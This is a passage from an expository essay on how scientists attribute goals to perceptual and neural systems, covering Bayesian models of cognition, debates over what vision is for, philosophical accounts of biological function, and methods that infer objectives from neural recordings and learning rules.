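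This is much better evidence than a fit with an adjustable prior, but it assumes that the students' beliefs match the real distribution. Michael Mozer and colleagues showed that a model in which each guess used only two memories fitted the data equally well, although the Bayesian model did better in later experiments. Griffiths and Tenenbaum also had to choose a loss function. They took the median of the possible life spans as the best prediction, which is correct if the loss is proportional to the size of the error. If the loss is proportional to the square of the error, the best prediction is the mean. For three equally likely life spans of 70, 80 and 99 years, the median is 80 and the mean is 83. With the prior fixed, however, a researcher can test which loss function better fits people's answers.

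Another way to measure a prior is to pass information along a chain of people, each of whom learns from the previous person's answers. If people learn by Bayesian inference, the information should gradually change to match their prior. Griffiths and colleagues mention experiments that estimated priors this way. But the method assumes that people are Bayesian, so a prior it produces is not fully independent evidence that they are.

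Griffiths and colleagues put the most emphasis on testing models in new conditions. This works only if the prior and the loss stay the same, or change in a way that the theorist can specify beforehand. Weiss and colleagues used one prior for computer-generated patterns and for the view from a moving car, which made their model easier to test. Bowers and Davis object that an optimal observer would not have the same expectations about an oncoming car as about a leaf in the wind, and they cite evidence that experience can change priors quickly. The objection is reasonable, but a theorist who accepts it can also explain away a failed prediction by saying that the new conditions evoked a new prior, much as Oaksford and Chater did with the cards. The rival explanations must also predict different results in the new conditions. Doubling the penalty for a miss, for example, would not distinguish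 the optimist from the pessimist.

Researchers can also measure limits separately, for instance by testing how much people can hold in short-term memory. Lieder and Griffiths allow a theorist to stop revising a model once it includes reasonable estimates of the limits, even if people still do substantially worse than it predicts. This rule allows the theorist to conclude that people are not optimal. To stop there, the theorist must assume that the model includes all the important limits, since anyone who suspects that one is missing has a reason to keep revising.

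The last remedy is to fix the goal beforehand. In some experiments, people watch moving dots and earn points for correctly judging whether more of them are moving left or right. People make more mistakes if they answer too quickly, but complete fewer trials if they wait too long. Rafal Bogacz and colleagues calculated how much evidence a person should gather to earn the most points per second, and later work found that people gather more than this. This result is informative only because the experimenters had fixed the goal. If they could have chosen it afterwards, they could have said that people care more about being right than about points.

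Even when an experiment fixes the goal, researchers could still say that participants pursued a different one, and that might be true. Lieder and Griffiths credit rational models with explaining several apparent biases by showing that people's goals differ from the ones experimenters intended. Fixing the goal therefore assumes that people adopt the goal they are given. It also does not prevent researchers from concentrating on tasks in which people do well. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* uses case studies to trace problems with Bayesian models to the selection of both tasks and models.

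Experimenters cannot set a retina's goal by offering it points, so a theorist who wants to specify that goal before looking at the data needs another reason for choosing it. Rational analysts have usually appealed to evolution.

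## What vision is for, and whether evolution can say

Vision scientists who disagree about what vision is for have all appealed to evolution. Evolution would give a reason to favor one of their answers if biologists could say what natural selection had shaped vision to do, but philosophers disagree about whether a trait's history determines its purpose at all.

### Shape or action

Marr began *Vision* by asking what it means to see, and suggested that a plain man would answer "to know what is where by looking". In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, he defined vision as a process that produces, from images, a description useful to the viewer and not cluttered with irrelevant information. What counts as useful depends on the animal. One kind of jumping spider has a retina made of two strips in a V. If it detects a red V on the back of something in front of it, it has found a mate, and otherwise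 it may have found a meal. People use vision for so many things that "useful" hardly narrows down the description.

In October 1973, Marr found a way to narrow the question of vision's purpose when the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington lectured at MIT about patients with damage to the parietal lobes.

- Patients with damage on the right side could recognise a bucket from the side, and knew its use, size and weight. When they saw it from above, they not only failed to recognise it but vehemently denied that it could be a bucket.
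- Patients with damage on the left had often lost their language, so they could not name the bucket or say what it was for. But they could convey that they had seen its shape correctly, even from an unusual angle.

Marr concluded that the brain stores an object's shape separately from its use, and that vision can deliver the shape of something the viewer does not recognise. Many computer scientists at the time assumed that it could not. One program picked out a telephone in a picture of an office by relying on the knowledge that desks have telephones on them and that telephones are black. Marr decided that the main job of vision was to derive a representation of shape, and that colour, texture and motion were secondary. He proposed three stages. The first describes changes of brightness in the image, the second describes the slant and rough distance of the visible surfaces, and the third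 describes the three-dimensional shape of each object regardless of viewpoint.

Warrington's patients are good evidence that seeing shapes is a separate capacity from recognising objects, but weaker evidence about what vision is for. Brain damage can also destroy colour vision and spare the perception of shape, so by the same reasoning colour vision is a separate capacity too, and Marr needed some other reason to rank shape above colour.

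The psychologist James Gibson thought that vision evolved to guide behaviour. On his view an animal sees affordances, the possibilities for action that its surroundings offer. For example, a surface that is level, wide and firm enough for the animal's weight affords walking. Marr credited Gibson with asking the right question, how we see a stable world from constantly changing sensations, but thought he had seriously underestimated how hard this is.

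Some actions do need very little description of the world. Suppose that an object of width S is at a distance D and approaches at a steady speed V. If it looks small, it fills an angle of about S/D, and this angle grows at a rate of SV/D². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

(S/D) ÷ (SV/D²) = D/V

which is the time left before a collision. A ball 0.2 metres wide that is 10 metres away and approaching at 5 metres a second fills an angle of 0.02 radians, which grows by 0.01 radians a second, so it will arrive in 2 seconds. An animal could duck in time without knowing the ball's size, distance or speed. Shagrir and Bechtel cite work by David Lee and Paul Reddish, who applied the idea in 1981 to gannets diving into the sea.

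Warren (2012), in *Does this computational theory solve the right problem?*, uses such results to argue that Marr was wrong to assume vision had to recover exact distances and angles that would serve for any action. People are much more reliable, he argues, at seeing qualitative features of a surface, such as its bumps, dips and ridges. Edelman (2012), in *Vision, reanimated and reimagined*, finds two hidden assumptions in the plain man's answer. The first is that a scene contains a definite set of objects to discover, although people who mark up the same photograph divide it differently. The second is that a full geometrical description would be useful. Edelman replies that the viewer would still have to interpret the geometry, and that even a complete list of labelled objects would not help somebody looking for "something to swat a fly with". He concludes that all vision serves the viewer's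 purposes.

The fly swatter example could also support Marr. Someone who has never swatted a fly can see that a rolled-up newspaper will do, which would be easy to explain if vision had already described the newspaper's shape. Tarr and Black (1994), in *A Computational and Evolutionary Perspective on the Role of Representation in Vision*, make a similar case in general terms. They accept that a special-purpose system is sometimes best, but argue partly from evolution that a collection of such systems could not perform the wide range of visual tasks that people do. *A moving observer in a three-dimensional world* points out that animals retrieve objects that are out of sight, so they must store some representation of them, though nobody yet knows its form.

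The two sides are closer than they sound. If describing shapes is a good way to prepare for actions that nobody can foresee, Marr could agree that vision is ultimately for guiding action and still hold that its task is to describe shape. The remaining dispute is about how general the description needs to be.

### Fitness and truth

Marr thought visual systems had evolved towards more general descriptions. His *In Defense of the Approach* argues that a frog does not really detect flies, only small moving black spots of about the right size, whereas people compute real properties of the surfaces around them. He thought objective descriptions made behaviour more flexible but needed a larger brain and took longer to compute.

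In *Computational evolutionary perception*, Hoffman and Singh (2012) accept this account of the frog and ask why people should be different. Natural selection favours fitness, an organism's success in surviving and reproducing, which depends on the organism as well as on the world. A steak adds to the fitness of a hungry tiger, but not to that of a full tiger looking for a mate or of a cow, hungry or not. Hoffman and Singh report that in simulated evolution, perceptual systems tuned only to fitness routinely outcompete those tuned to truth.

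A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an animal has to choose between two ponds. Each contains 1 to 6 units of some mineral, with all six amounts equally likely. Too little or too much is bad for the animal, so the six amounts are worth 1, 3, 6, 6, 3 and 1 to it. The animal has only two sensations.

- If one sensation stands for 1 to 3 units and the other for 4 to 6, the animal perceives a truth about the amount. But ponds of both kinds are worth 3.33 on average, so it may as well choose at random.
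- If one sensation stands for 3 or 4 units and the other for any other amount, ponds of the better kind are worth 6 and the rest 2 on average. At least one of the two ponds is of the better kind with probability 5/9, so the animal gets 4.22 on average.

Marr's point about flexibility applies when the animal's needs vary. Suppose that each extra unit is worth 1 more on some days and 1 less on others, and that the animal knows which kind of day it is. Perceiving whether a pond has more or less of the mineral now gives an average of 4.25 on both kinds of day, while the sensations that worked well before give only 3.5, the same as choosing at random. Whether selection favours truth therefore depends on how many uses an animal has for the same information. People have very many, which gives Marr some support. However, Hoffman and Singh also make the more radical claim that our perceptions may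 lack any terms for describing the world truly.

Observing an animal's choices would not easily settle the matter, because a change in its beliefs can offset the effect of a change in its losses on what it chooses. "Increasing fitness" is also too general to be the task of vision, since selection shaped lungs and claws to increase fitness too. A vision scientist needs to know what vision in particular contributes to fitness.

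### Two visual streams

Brain research has changed how scientists answer the question of what vision is for. Signals leave the primary visual cortex along two main routes, a ventral stream to the temporal lobe and a dorsal stream to the parietal lobe. In 1983 Mortimer Mishkin, Leslie Ungerleider and Kathleen Macko proposed that the ventral stream identifies objects and the dorsal stream locates them, which divides Marr's "what is where" between the two streams. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale argued in 1995 that the dorsal stream instead serves action.

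Some of their best-known evidence came from D.F., a woman whose ventral stream had been damaged by carbon monoxide. She did badly when they asked her to turn a card to match the angle of a slot, but when they asked her to post the card through it, she turned the card correctly as she reached. Some patients with parietal damage have the opposite problem, and can describe an object but not reach for it accurately. D.F.'s success is hard to explain if the dorsal stream only locates things, because she also had to match the slot's angle. It is easier to explain if the dorsal stream guides the hand.

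Shagrir and Bechtel use the two streams to show that work on a mechanism can lead scientists to revise their account of its task. Before anyone had traced the two streams, scientists had little reason to separate seeing what something is from using vision to pick it up. The discovery also makes it easier to accept parts of both Marr's and Gibson's views, since one stream might produce descriptions of objects while the other guides action.

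The evidence that decided between the two accounts of the dorsal stream was what patients could still do, which experimenters had to describe in terms of tasks, such as posting a card. Anatomy alone did not settle the question, because supporters of both accounts agreed about where the stream went. The two streams are also not fully separate, since they exchange signals at several points and both send signals to an area that controls eye movements. Even if the dorsal stream does guide the hand, selection may not have favoured it for doing so.

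### The case for reconstructing selection

In 2015 the vision scientist Barton Anderson argued that computational theorists have to separate such effects from purposes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A computational theory describes what the brain does in terms of a goal, so it attributes a purpose.
2. A capacity has a purpose only because of the history of selection that produced it.
3. A visual system can also do things that played no part in that history. These are by-products.
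4. So a theorist has to reconstruct what selection favoured, in order to tell the system's "natural tasks" from its by-products.

He adds that we can't establish a proposed goal just by showing, with a Bayesian model, that people's behaviour would be a rational way to pursue it. He is right, because a by-product could pass the same test.

Premise 1 is true of Marr's theories, but van Rooij and Baggio would reject it for their own, which describe capacities without saying what those capacities are for. They still have a reason to care about by-products, because a theorist who mistakes a by-product for a purpose can also get the mechanism wrong. Elber-Dorozko, in *Can neuroscientists ask the wrong questions?*, imagines a scientist who comes across a light bulb for the first time, notices that it gives off heat, and builds a radiator to model how it does this. Both devices warm up when connected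 to electricity, but the scientist has missed that the bulb's heat comes from a mechanism designed to give light. Elber-Dorozko thinks the same mistake is likely with chess. Brains did not evolve to play it, so a program built only to play chess will probably not work the way a human player's brain does.

Animal heat is a real example of the problem. Biologists came to regard it as waste, but brown fat seems to exist to produce heat. A calorimeter would measure the same kind of heat in both cases. On Barton Anderson's view, the difference is in what selection favoured.

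It can be hard to discover which of a trait's effects selection favoured. According to one theory, the ancestors of mammals evolved a fast metabolism because a warm body had advantages of its own. In 1979 Albert Bennett and John Ruben proposed instead that selection had favoured stamina, and that producing more heat at rest was a by-product. Biologists disagree about this even though heat is easy to measure.

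Scientists can sometimes make progress without a complete reconstruction. Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, describes how people have speculated for five centuries that the narwhal's tusk is a weapon, a rudder or an ice pick. He favours the view that it is a sense organ. The tusk has tiny channels open to the sea, and water becomes saltier under newly formed ice, so a narwhal could use its tusk to detect where ice will stop it from surfacing to breathe. When researchers ran salt and fresh water over the tusks of six males, the salt water raised their heart rates by 15 per cent.

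This experiment is evidence that the tusk can sense salt, but a recording from the tusk cannot show that selection favoured it for doing so. It is more informative that most females have no tusk. Females have to breathe too, so the main reason for the tusk is more likely to be something that matters only to males, such as competition for mates. Comparing the sexes tells us something about the tusk's history without our having to work out how much each effect added to the fitness of past narwhals. Biologists therefore don't always need everything that premise 4 requires.

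Even a known evolutionary history can fit several descriptions of what vision is for. Our ancestors benefited from telling zebras from tigers, but we could describe selection as favouring that ability, the ability to recognise animals, or the ability to recognise objects in general. Elber-Dorozko discusses this "grain problem" and credits Anthony Atkinson and Michael Wheeler with the observation that one can describe both the problems an animal faced and its traits in finer or coarser detail. She replies that history is still useful for excluding implausible tasks, such as playing chess. That seems right, but history is less useful for choosing between Marr and Gibson. An ancestor who saw the shape of a branch more accurately would usually have grasped it more securely too, so selection would have favoured both together.

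### Three accounts of biological purpose

Premise 2 is the most controversial part of Barton Anderson's argument, because philosophers disagree about what a biological purpose is. According to *Nature's Purposes*, a collection of work on the subject, they even disagree about whether saying that the heart is for pumping blood explains anything. Three accounts of biological purpose are especially relevant here.

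- **Selected effects.** Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander hold that a part's purpose is whatever earlier parts of the same kind did that caused selection to favour them. The heart is for pumping blood and not for making a thumping sound, because only the pumping helped our ancestors to survive.
- **Contribution to a chosen capacity.** For Robert Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system that an investigator wants to explain. If the capacity is circulation, the heart's function is to pump. If it is the body's capacity to reveal heart disease to a doctor with a stethoscope, its function is to thump.
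- **Present contribution.** On the third kind of account, a part's purpose is what it regularly contributes now to the organism's goals, such as survival. Piccinini defends a version of this. Others speak of self-maintenance, since the heart helps to keep alive the body that keeps the heart alive.

We can test these accounts on two of Marr's animals. Suppose a frog snaps at a lead pellet rolling past, and a housefly chases a distant elephant.

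| Account | The frog and the pellet | The fly and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | A failure, because snapping spread by catching food | A failure, because chasing spread by catching mates |
| Chosen capacity | A failure if the investigator is explaining how frogs feed | A failure if the investigator is explaining how flies mate |
| Present contribution | A failure, because snapping now helps frogs by feeding them | A failure only if reproduction is one of the fly's goals |

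The frog example shows a gap in the selected-effects account. Philosophers also use purposes to explain what mental states are about, hoping for an account consistent with the natural sciences, and here Millikan and Neander disagree. Millikan takes the signal in the frog's brain to mean that food is present, because snapping serves its purpose only if there is food, so the signal is false when the frog snaps at a pellet. Neander takes it to mean that something small, dark and moving is present, because that is what the cells were selected to respond to, so the signal is true even though the frog goes hungry. In the ponds where frogs evolved, most small, dark, moving things were food, so Millikan and Neander can agree about every event in the frog's history and still disagree about which part of it determines what the signal means.

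Cummins's account avoids this problem, but it cannot show that either animal has made a mistake in its own right. An investigator studying how flies steer will explain a fly's pursuit of an elephant in the same way as its pursuit of another fly, and will count neither as a failure. A housefly 7 millimetres long and 21 centimetres away fills the same visual angle as a stretch of elephant 3 metres long and 90 metres away, since 7/210 and 3/90 are both 1/30, so the steering system cannot tell them apart by size alone. Cummins's account fits Reichardt and Poggio's equations, but not Marr's complaint that the fly's perceptual system is inadequate.

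The present-contribution account does support Marr's complaint, but a defender has to say which frogs count and over how long a period, because snapping never feeds a frog in a tank that contains only pellets. The fly raises a different problem, since catching a mate does nothing to keep the individual fly alive. Piccinini deals with this by including reproduction among an organism's goals. This is reasonable, but a critic may suspect that reproduction looks like a goal only because we know that organisms evolved.

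A circuit's success rate is also a poor guide to its purpose. If catching a mate is worth 100 units of energy to the fly and each chase uses 1, the fly gains on average by chasing everything of the right apparent size, as long as more than one target in a hundred is a mate. Selection could therefore favour a circuit that fails nearly every time. Millikan's example is sperm, very few of which fertilise an egg.

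### Same circuit, different purpose

On the selected-effects account, two identical circuits could have different purposes. The killer fly, a relative of the housefly, chases small insects through the air and eats them. If it had exactly the same circuit from eye to wing as a male housefly, a physiologist who recorded from both circuits would find no difference, although one would be for catching prey and the other for catching mates.

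The present-contribution account also gives these circuits different purposes, but a biologist could discover them by watching what each fly does with its catch. On the selected-effects account, watching might not be enough. If a few houseflies had recently started to eat what they caught, the chase would still be for mating until selection had favoured it for providing food. So on this account, even a complete description of the animal as it is now, including its circuits, would not logically guarantee a conclusion about purpose.

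In Donald Davidson's 1987 thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, assembles an exact duplicate of Davidson from other molecules. The duplicate has no ancestors, so on the selected-effects account its eyes are not for seeing. Many people find this hard to believe, because if the duplicate developed a cataract, an eye doctor would know how to treat it.

Another objection is that biologists often assign purposes without knowing the history. William Harvey worked out that the heart pumps blood around the body more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. Defenders of selected effects can reply that their account concerns what purposes are, not how people discover them. People could likewise recognise water before they knew its chemical composition. The reply also helps with Davidson's duplicate. Real eyes do have ancestors, and an organ so complicated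 and well suited to forming images is very unlikely to have arisen by chance. The structure of an eye is therefore good evidence of its history, though it does not guarantee it.

### Purpose without history

People who doubt that history matters can point to systems that correct their own errors. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed that purposeful behaviour is behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the difference between a system's present state and its goal drives it towards the goal. An observer could then identify the goal by disturbing the system and seeing what state it returns to.

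A reflex that steadies our vision is a good example. When your head turns right at 10 degrees a second, your eyes turn left at about the same speed, which keeps the image still on the retina. If you put on spectacles that double the size of everything, your eyes need to turn at 20 degrees a second. At first they turn too slowly, so the world appears to slide about. Frederick Miles and James Fuller found in 1974 that when monkeys wore magnifying spectacles for several days, their eyes came to move much faster as their heads turned, even in the dark. The monkeys' nervous systems had changed the reflex in the direction that steadied the image.

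This change is strong evidence that the reflex is for keeping the image still, and the experimenters did not need to know anything about monkey evolution to obtain it. It is much better evidence than a good fit between the reflex and an objective, because a theory that gave the reflex another purpose would not obviously predict the change. But it does not solve the grain problem, because keeping the image still also makes it sharper, and either might be the purpose.

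Correcting errors is not enough to give a system a purpose. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom when someone pushes it, but being at the bottom is not its purpose. We can exclude the marble by requiring a separate part that detects the error, but this still admits systems that correct towards the wrong state. A thermostat with a faulty sensor might correct every disturbance but hold a room at 30 degrees when its owner has set it to 20. We would infer from its behaviour that 30 degrees was the goal.

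A supporter of selected effects can also explain why error correction seems persuasive. The monkeys' reflex changed because earlier versions of it had let the image slip, so the new reflex also has a history, though it spans days rather than millions of years. Elber-Dorozko allows for this by including learning and development in the relevant history. Davidson's duplicate could then acquire purposes by learning, perhaps soon after it came into existence.

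Error correction isn't necessary for purpose either. Marr described the systems that steer a housefly as inflexible, so a fly that chases elephants presumably keeps chasing them. In the 1940s Roger Sperry rotated the eyes of frogs by half a turn. When he held a lure above them they struck downwards, and they never learned to correct their aim. If purpose required error correction, we could not say that the frogs' snapping had failed, even though they would have starved with food in front of them.

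## Estimating objectives from neural recordings and trained networks

Atick, Laughlin and the Bayesian modellers chose a goal before comparing it with a circuit or behaviour. Some neuroscientists have instead recorded a circuit's activity and tried to calculate an objective from it. Others have trained artificial networks on different tasks to see which task produces the network most like a brain.

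### Rewards from firing patterns

In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives an agent rewards for reaching certain states, and the agent learns to act in ways that collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the agent's actions. For example, if an agent in a maze keeps heading for the bottom right-hand corner, the reward is probably there.

Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, apply this idea to neurons that send signals to one another. They treat each neuron as an agent that can either fire or stay silent. The state it acts in consists of the activity of the whole network and any input from outside. They assume that the neurons fire in the way that maximises

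average reward − λ × Σ (information neuron i carries about the other neurons and the input)

The second term, weighted by λ, is a coding cost that limits how closely a neuron's firing can depend on what is happening around it. With this term included, generally only one reward fits the neurons' behaviour.

If the network has no outside input, the reward for each state has a simple formula:

reward = nλ Σ log [p(σᵢ | the others) / p(σᵢ)] + a constant

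Here n is the number of neurons and σᵢ is the state of neuron i, either firing or silent. The denominator is how often neuron i is in its current state overall, and the numerator is how often it is in that state when the other neurons are in their current states. We can set λ to 1, since it only changes the scale.

Suppose two neurons both fire 40 per cent of the time, are both silent 40 per cent of the time, and each fire alone 10 per cent of the time. Each neuron fires half the time overall, but 80 per cent of the time when the other is firing. States where the neurons match have a reward of 2 × 2 × ln(0.8/0.5), or 1.88, and states where they differ have a reward of 2 × 2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or −3.67. On this analysis, the network's objective is for its neurons to match. If the two neurons fired independently, every state would have the same reward.

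However, the formula turns any correlation into a reward. One version of the method describes neural activity with the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets. Neighbouring atoms in a magnet tend to point the same way, and two atoms with the probabilities above would get the same rewards as the two neurons, though nobody thinks matching is the atoms' goal. A reward calculated from one set of recordings therefore redescribes those recordings on the assumption that the network is optimal, but does not test that assumption.

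Chalk and colleagues propose testing an estimated objective by changing the circuit's conditions. They suggest that a circuit's objective stays the same when its surroundings or parts change, while its firing adapts. In one simulation, they set up eight neurons to produce exactly two spikes in response to one input and exactly six in response to another. The responses of single neurons revealed little about this objective, but the calculated rewards fell into two groups, with the high rewards at two and six spikes. They then made one of the inputs rarer, or removed a neuron, and used the calculated reward to predict how the network would fire.

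If the network loses one of its eight neurons, the remaining seven have to change how they respond to keep producing two spikes or six. A magnet that lost an atom would not compensate in this way. So if a real circuit compensated as predicted, that would be good evidence that it had the objective, for much the same reason that the monkeys' adjustment to magnifying spectacles was good evidence about their reflex. But the compensation in the study was simulated. Chalk and colleagues calculated the best firing pattern under the true reward and compared it with the best pattern under the inferred one. They showed that if there is a reward, the method can recover it from enough data, and they accept that real networks may adapt only partly.

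Efficient coding does not specify which messages are worth sending, and a second simulation addresses this gap. Seven neurons received an image of seven pixels, and the simulation rewarded them for carrying information about whether at least four pixels were on. Each neuron's firing changed smoothly with the number of pixels that were on, so the cut-off at four was hard to see in the firing. It was clear in the inferred reward, because the only feature of the image that affected this reward was whether at least four pixels were on.

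These networks were tiny because a network of n neurons has 2ⁿ states. That is 256 states for eight neurons but more than a million billion for fifty, too many for any recording to cover. For larger networks, a theorist has to assume something about the form of the reward. Chalk and colleagues tried three assumptions on a ring of twelve neurons whose true objective was to have exactly four neighbouring neurons active: that only a few states had any reward, that the reward depended on pairs of neurons, and that it depended only on how many neurons were firing. All three gave rewards reasonably close to the true one in the states the network usually visited. But when the coding cost rose, the reward based only on the number of active neurons failed to predict the new firing pattern.

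The method also requires several assumptions about the circuit before any recordings come in:

- All the neurons share one reward, and each fires in the best way given how the others behave.
- The network's next state depends only on its present state and input.
- The coding cost is the only explicit limit on the neurons.
- The network is exactly optimal.

The assumption about limits affects how to interpret the inferred reward. Real neurons use energy when they fire, so a network might avoid states with many spikes just to save energy. The method would then assign those states a low reward, and a theorist could mistake saving energy for part of the circuit's purpose.

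### A rat and a lever

Other researchers have inferred a reward from an animal's behaviour and then looked for it in the brain. In *NeuRL* (Kalweit, Kalweit and colleagues, 2022), rats had to hold down a lever for 1.6 seconds until they felt a vibration, then release it within 0.6 seconds to get sugar water. The method assumes that a rat's probability of taking an action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the long-term value of that action to the rat.

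The inferred reward reproduced exactly how often each of two rats released the lever at each moment. This match is little evidence that the reward is right, because the method can find a reward that reproduces any pattern of behaviour. Suppose that at some moment before the vibration a rat releases the lever 20 per cent of the time and holds on 80 per cent. The method then assigns holding on a value ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, higher than releasing. It assigns the same values whether the rat sometimes prefers to let go, misjudges the time or loses its grip. We know that early releases are mistakes because the experimenters gave sugar water only for correct releases.

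Kalweit and colleagues then trained a network to predict the inferred reward from the activity of about 30 neurons in each rat. In trials the network had not seen, its predicted rewards gave the correct release time to within a fifth of a second 36 per cent of the time for one rat and 44 per cent for the other. A network that predicted actions directly from neural activity managed 21 and 34 per cent. Predicting the inferred reward first therefore helped to predict what the rats would do. But a quantity can help to predict behaviour without being what the neurons are for.

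A related project, *Inferring Inference* (Vasudeva Raju, Li and colleagues, 2023), aims to recover an algorithm. The researchers assume that the brain infers the hidden causes of what it senses by message passing, in which each variable repeatedly updates its estimate using messages from its neighbours, and the same formula produces every message. From the activity of a simulated brain, they recovered the variables, the connections between them and the formula, but they could not distinguish between combinations of connections and formula that produce the same messages. For instance, doubling the strength of every connection while making the formula half as sensitive to strength would leave the messages unchanged. If the method works on real recordings, it could tell us a great deal about the algorithmic level. The researchers make clear that the goal of inferring hidden causes comes from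 their own hypothesis.

### Measuring closeness to an optimum

Real circuits are unlikely to be perfect at anything, so it may be more useful to ask how close a circuit comes to being the best at a proposed goal. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, do this with what they call an optimisation prior. The theorist proposes an objective U that gives a score to each possible setting θ of the circuit's parameters. Before any recordings come in, each setting has the probability

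P(θ | β) = e^(βU(θ)) / Z(β)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is zero, all settings are equally probable. The larger β is, the more the probability concentrates on the settings with the highest scores. (This prior describes what a scientist expects of a circuit, whereas the priors in Bayesian models of behaviour describe what an animal expects of the world.)

The theorist then multiplies this prior by the probability of the recordings under each setting. The objective influences the result most when recordings are scarce, and less as they accumulate. Combining the two helps when a goal has several equally good solutions. Młynarski and colleagues describe a simulated neuron that has to signal as much as it can about whether a predator, a prey animal or a mate is present. Four combinations of position and slope for its response curve are equally good. A theorist could not deduce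 from the goal alone which combination a particular neuron will have, but a few recordings might be enough to identify it.

The same formula can test whether a circuit is optimised at all. Suppose a circuit has ten possible settings. One scores 1, one scores 0.8, and the other eight score 0. Recordings show that the circuit has the setting that scores 0.8.

1. If β is zero, the probability of this setting is 1 in 10.
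2. If e^β is 32, the best setting has a weight of 32, the next has a weight of 32^0.8, which is 16, and the other eight have a weight of 1 each. The probability of the observed setting is 16/56, or about 29 per cent.
3. No other value of β makes it more probable, so the best estimate of β is ln 32, or about 3.5.

Młynarski and colleagues test whether the improvement from 10 to 29 per cent is meaningful by comparing it with what random settings would achieve. In this example, two of the ten settings would do at least this well, so a circuit with a random setting would do so one time in five. If five unrelated circuits all had one of the top two settings, the probability of this happening by chance would be 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125.

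The result depends on which settings the theorist considers possible. Adding another ninety settings that all fail would reduce the share of random circuits that pass from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, without any change to the circuit itself. Młynarski and colleagues acknowledge that the range of settings can affect the conclusions.

A more serious limitation is that the test compares a proposed goal with no optimisation, not with other goals. A heart that pumps strongly may also thump loudly, so a test using loudness as the objective could well indicate that hearts are optimised for thumping. Młynarski and colleagues do allow an objective to have adjustable parts, such as the weight given to saving energy, and estimate these from the data. They can therefore use the data to select a goal from a family, but a theorist must first specify which goals the family includes.

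### High scores on hard problems

A high score is also less informative when it is easy to get. Bialek (2026), in *Optimization principles, revisited*, argues that a theorist must identify a problem that is hard for the organism to solve. If randomly assembled circuits would do nearly as well as the best one, the claim that a circuit maximises some quantity predicts very little about its structure.

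The receptors in an insect's eye form a regular lattice, while those in a human eye are scattered irregularly. Bialek and his collaborators calculated how much information 1,141 receptors would collect from natural scenes. A regular lattice was the best arrangement they found, but over a wide range of conditions a completely random one was only a few per cent worse. An irregular arrangement can therefore be close to optimal. But our receptors' near-perfect score is poor evidence that they are positioned to collect information, because almost any arrangement would have scored nearly as well.

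The blowfly's H1 neuron responds when the whole scene moves. From the interval between two of its spikes, an observer can tell a movement of 0.12 degrees from one of 0.24 degrees about three-quarters of the time, even though the difference is only about a tenth of the spacing between the fly's receptors. Bialek finds that for roughly the first 30 milliseconds, the neuron's precision is within a factor of two of the limit set by blur in the lenses and noise in the receptors. Few random circuits would do as well, so the result is good evidence that the circuit is suited to estimating motion.

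The way insects seem to estimate motion looks like a mistake, however. If a pattern moves without changing, its velocity is

v = −(rate of change of brightness in time) / (rate of change of brightness in space)

Dividing the rate at which brightness changes at a fixed point by the brightness gradient across the image, then reversing the sign, gives the pattern's speed. For example, if brightness increases by 2 units per degree towards the right and the pattern moves right at 10 degrees a second, brightness at a fixed point falls by 20 units a second, and −(−20)/2 is 10. Experiments since the 1950s have suggested that insects instead multiply signals from neighbouring receptors. With this method, doubling the contrast of the image quadruples the estimated speed.

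Multiplying may still be the better method in practice, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors. If the true change across space is 0.2 units per degree but the eye registers 0.1, the estimated speed doubles. To test this in natural conditions, Bialek's colleagues built a 187-pixel camera that imitates a fly's eye and carried it through the woods while sensors recorded how fast it turned. They used the recordings to calculate the estimate with the smallest average squared error. For most of what the camera recorded, the best estimate was close to what multiplication would give.

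The researchers measured the fly's surroundings instead of guessing at them, which improves on a model with an adjustable prior. Their work shows that a strange computation can be good for a given task. But they still chose the task, which was to estimate velocity with the smallest squared error, and Bialek says that they have yet to test the theory's predictions in detail against neurons' responses.

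### Learning rules

Neural circuits change as animals learn, mainly because synapses, the connections between neurons, get stronger or weaker. If these changes improve something, the rules that govern them might show what it is. Beniaguev (2023) proposes in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* that scientists could in principle use such rules to find the objective of any neural circuit, and explicitly places this objective at Marr's computational level.

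One of his examples is Erkki Oja's learning rule. A neuron that follows this rule comes to respond to whichever combination of its inputs varies the most. If the inputs come from two neighbouring receptors in the retina, that combination is the sum of their signals, which varies much more than the difference. So in this case a rule about single synapses does imply an objective for the whole neuron.

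Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, give a general condition. Let W stand for the strengths of all the synapses, ΔW for a small change in them, and L for a quantity that learning is supposed to reduce. The change reduces L if

(slope of L at W) · ΔW < 0

To check this, one multiplies the change in each synapse's strength by the slope of L with respect to that strength, then adds the products. The sum should be negative.

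Many objectives can meet this condition for the same learning rule. Suppose a neuron has two synapses, with strengths w₁ and w₂, and each loses 10 per cent of its strength at every step. This reduces w₁² + w₂², but it also reduces w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and many other quantities that are smallest when both strengths are zero. Bredenberg and Savin show that infinitely many objectives can share a minimum, and conclude that one can easily be mistaken for another.

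A theorist can narrow the choice by assuming that learning takes the steepest route downhill, with each change proportional to the slope. The rule in the example then fits w₁² + w₂² but not w₁⁴ + w₂⁴. But if the second synapse loses 20 per cent at each step while the first loses 10, there are again two explanations. Learning might be following the slope of w₁² + 2w₂² at the same speed in both synapses, or the slope of w₁² + w₂² with the second synapse learning twice as fast. This is the same difficulty of separating a goal from the limits on pursuing it. There is also little reason to expect real synapses to take the steepest route, because even in simple networks the usual ways to calculate it need information from distant parts of the network, which a synapse does not have.

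A learning rule can still be evidence against a proposed objective, and sometimes against every objective. For example, a rule might move the two strengths in a circle, back to where they began. No quantity can fall at every step and return to its original value, so this rule would not be reducing any objective.

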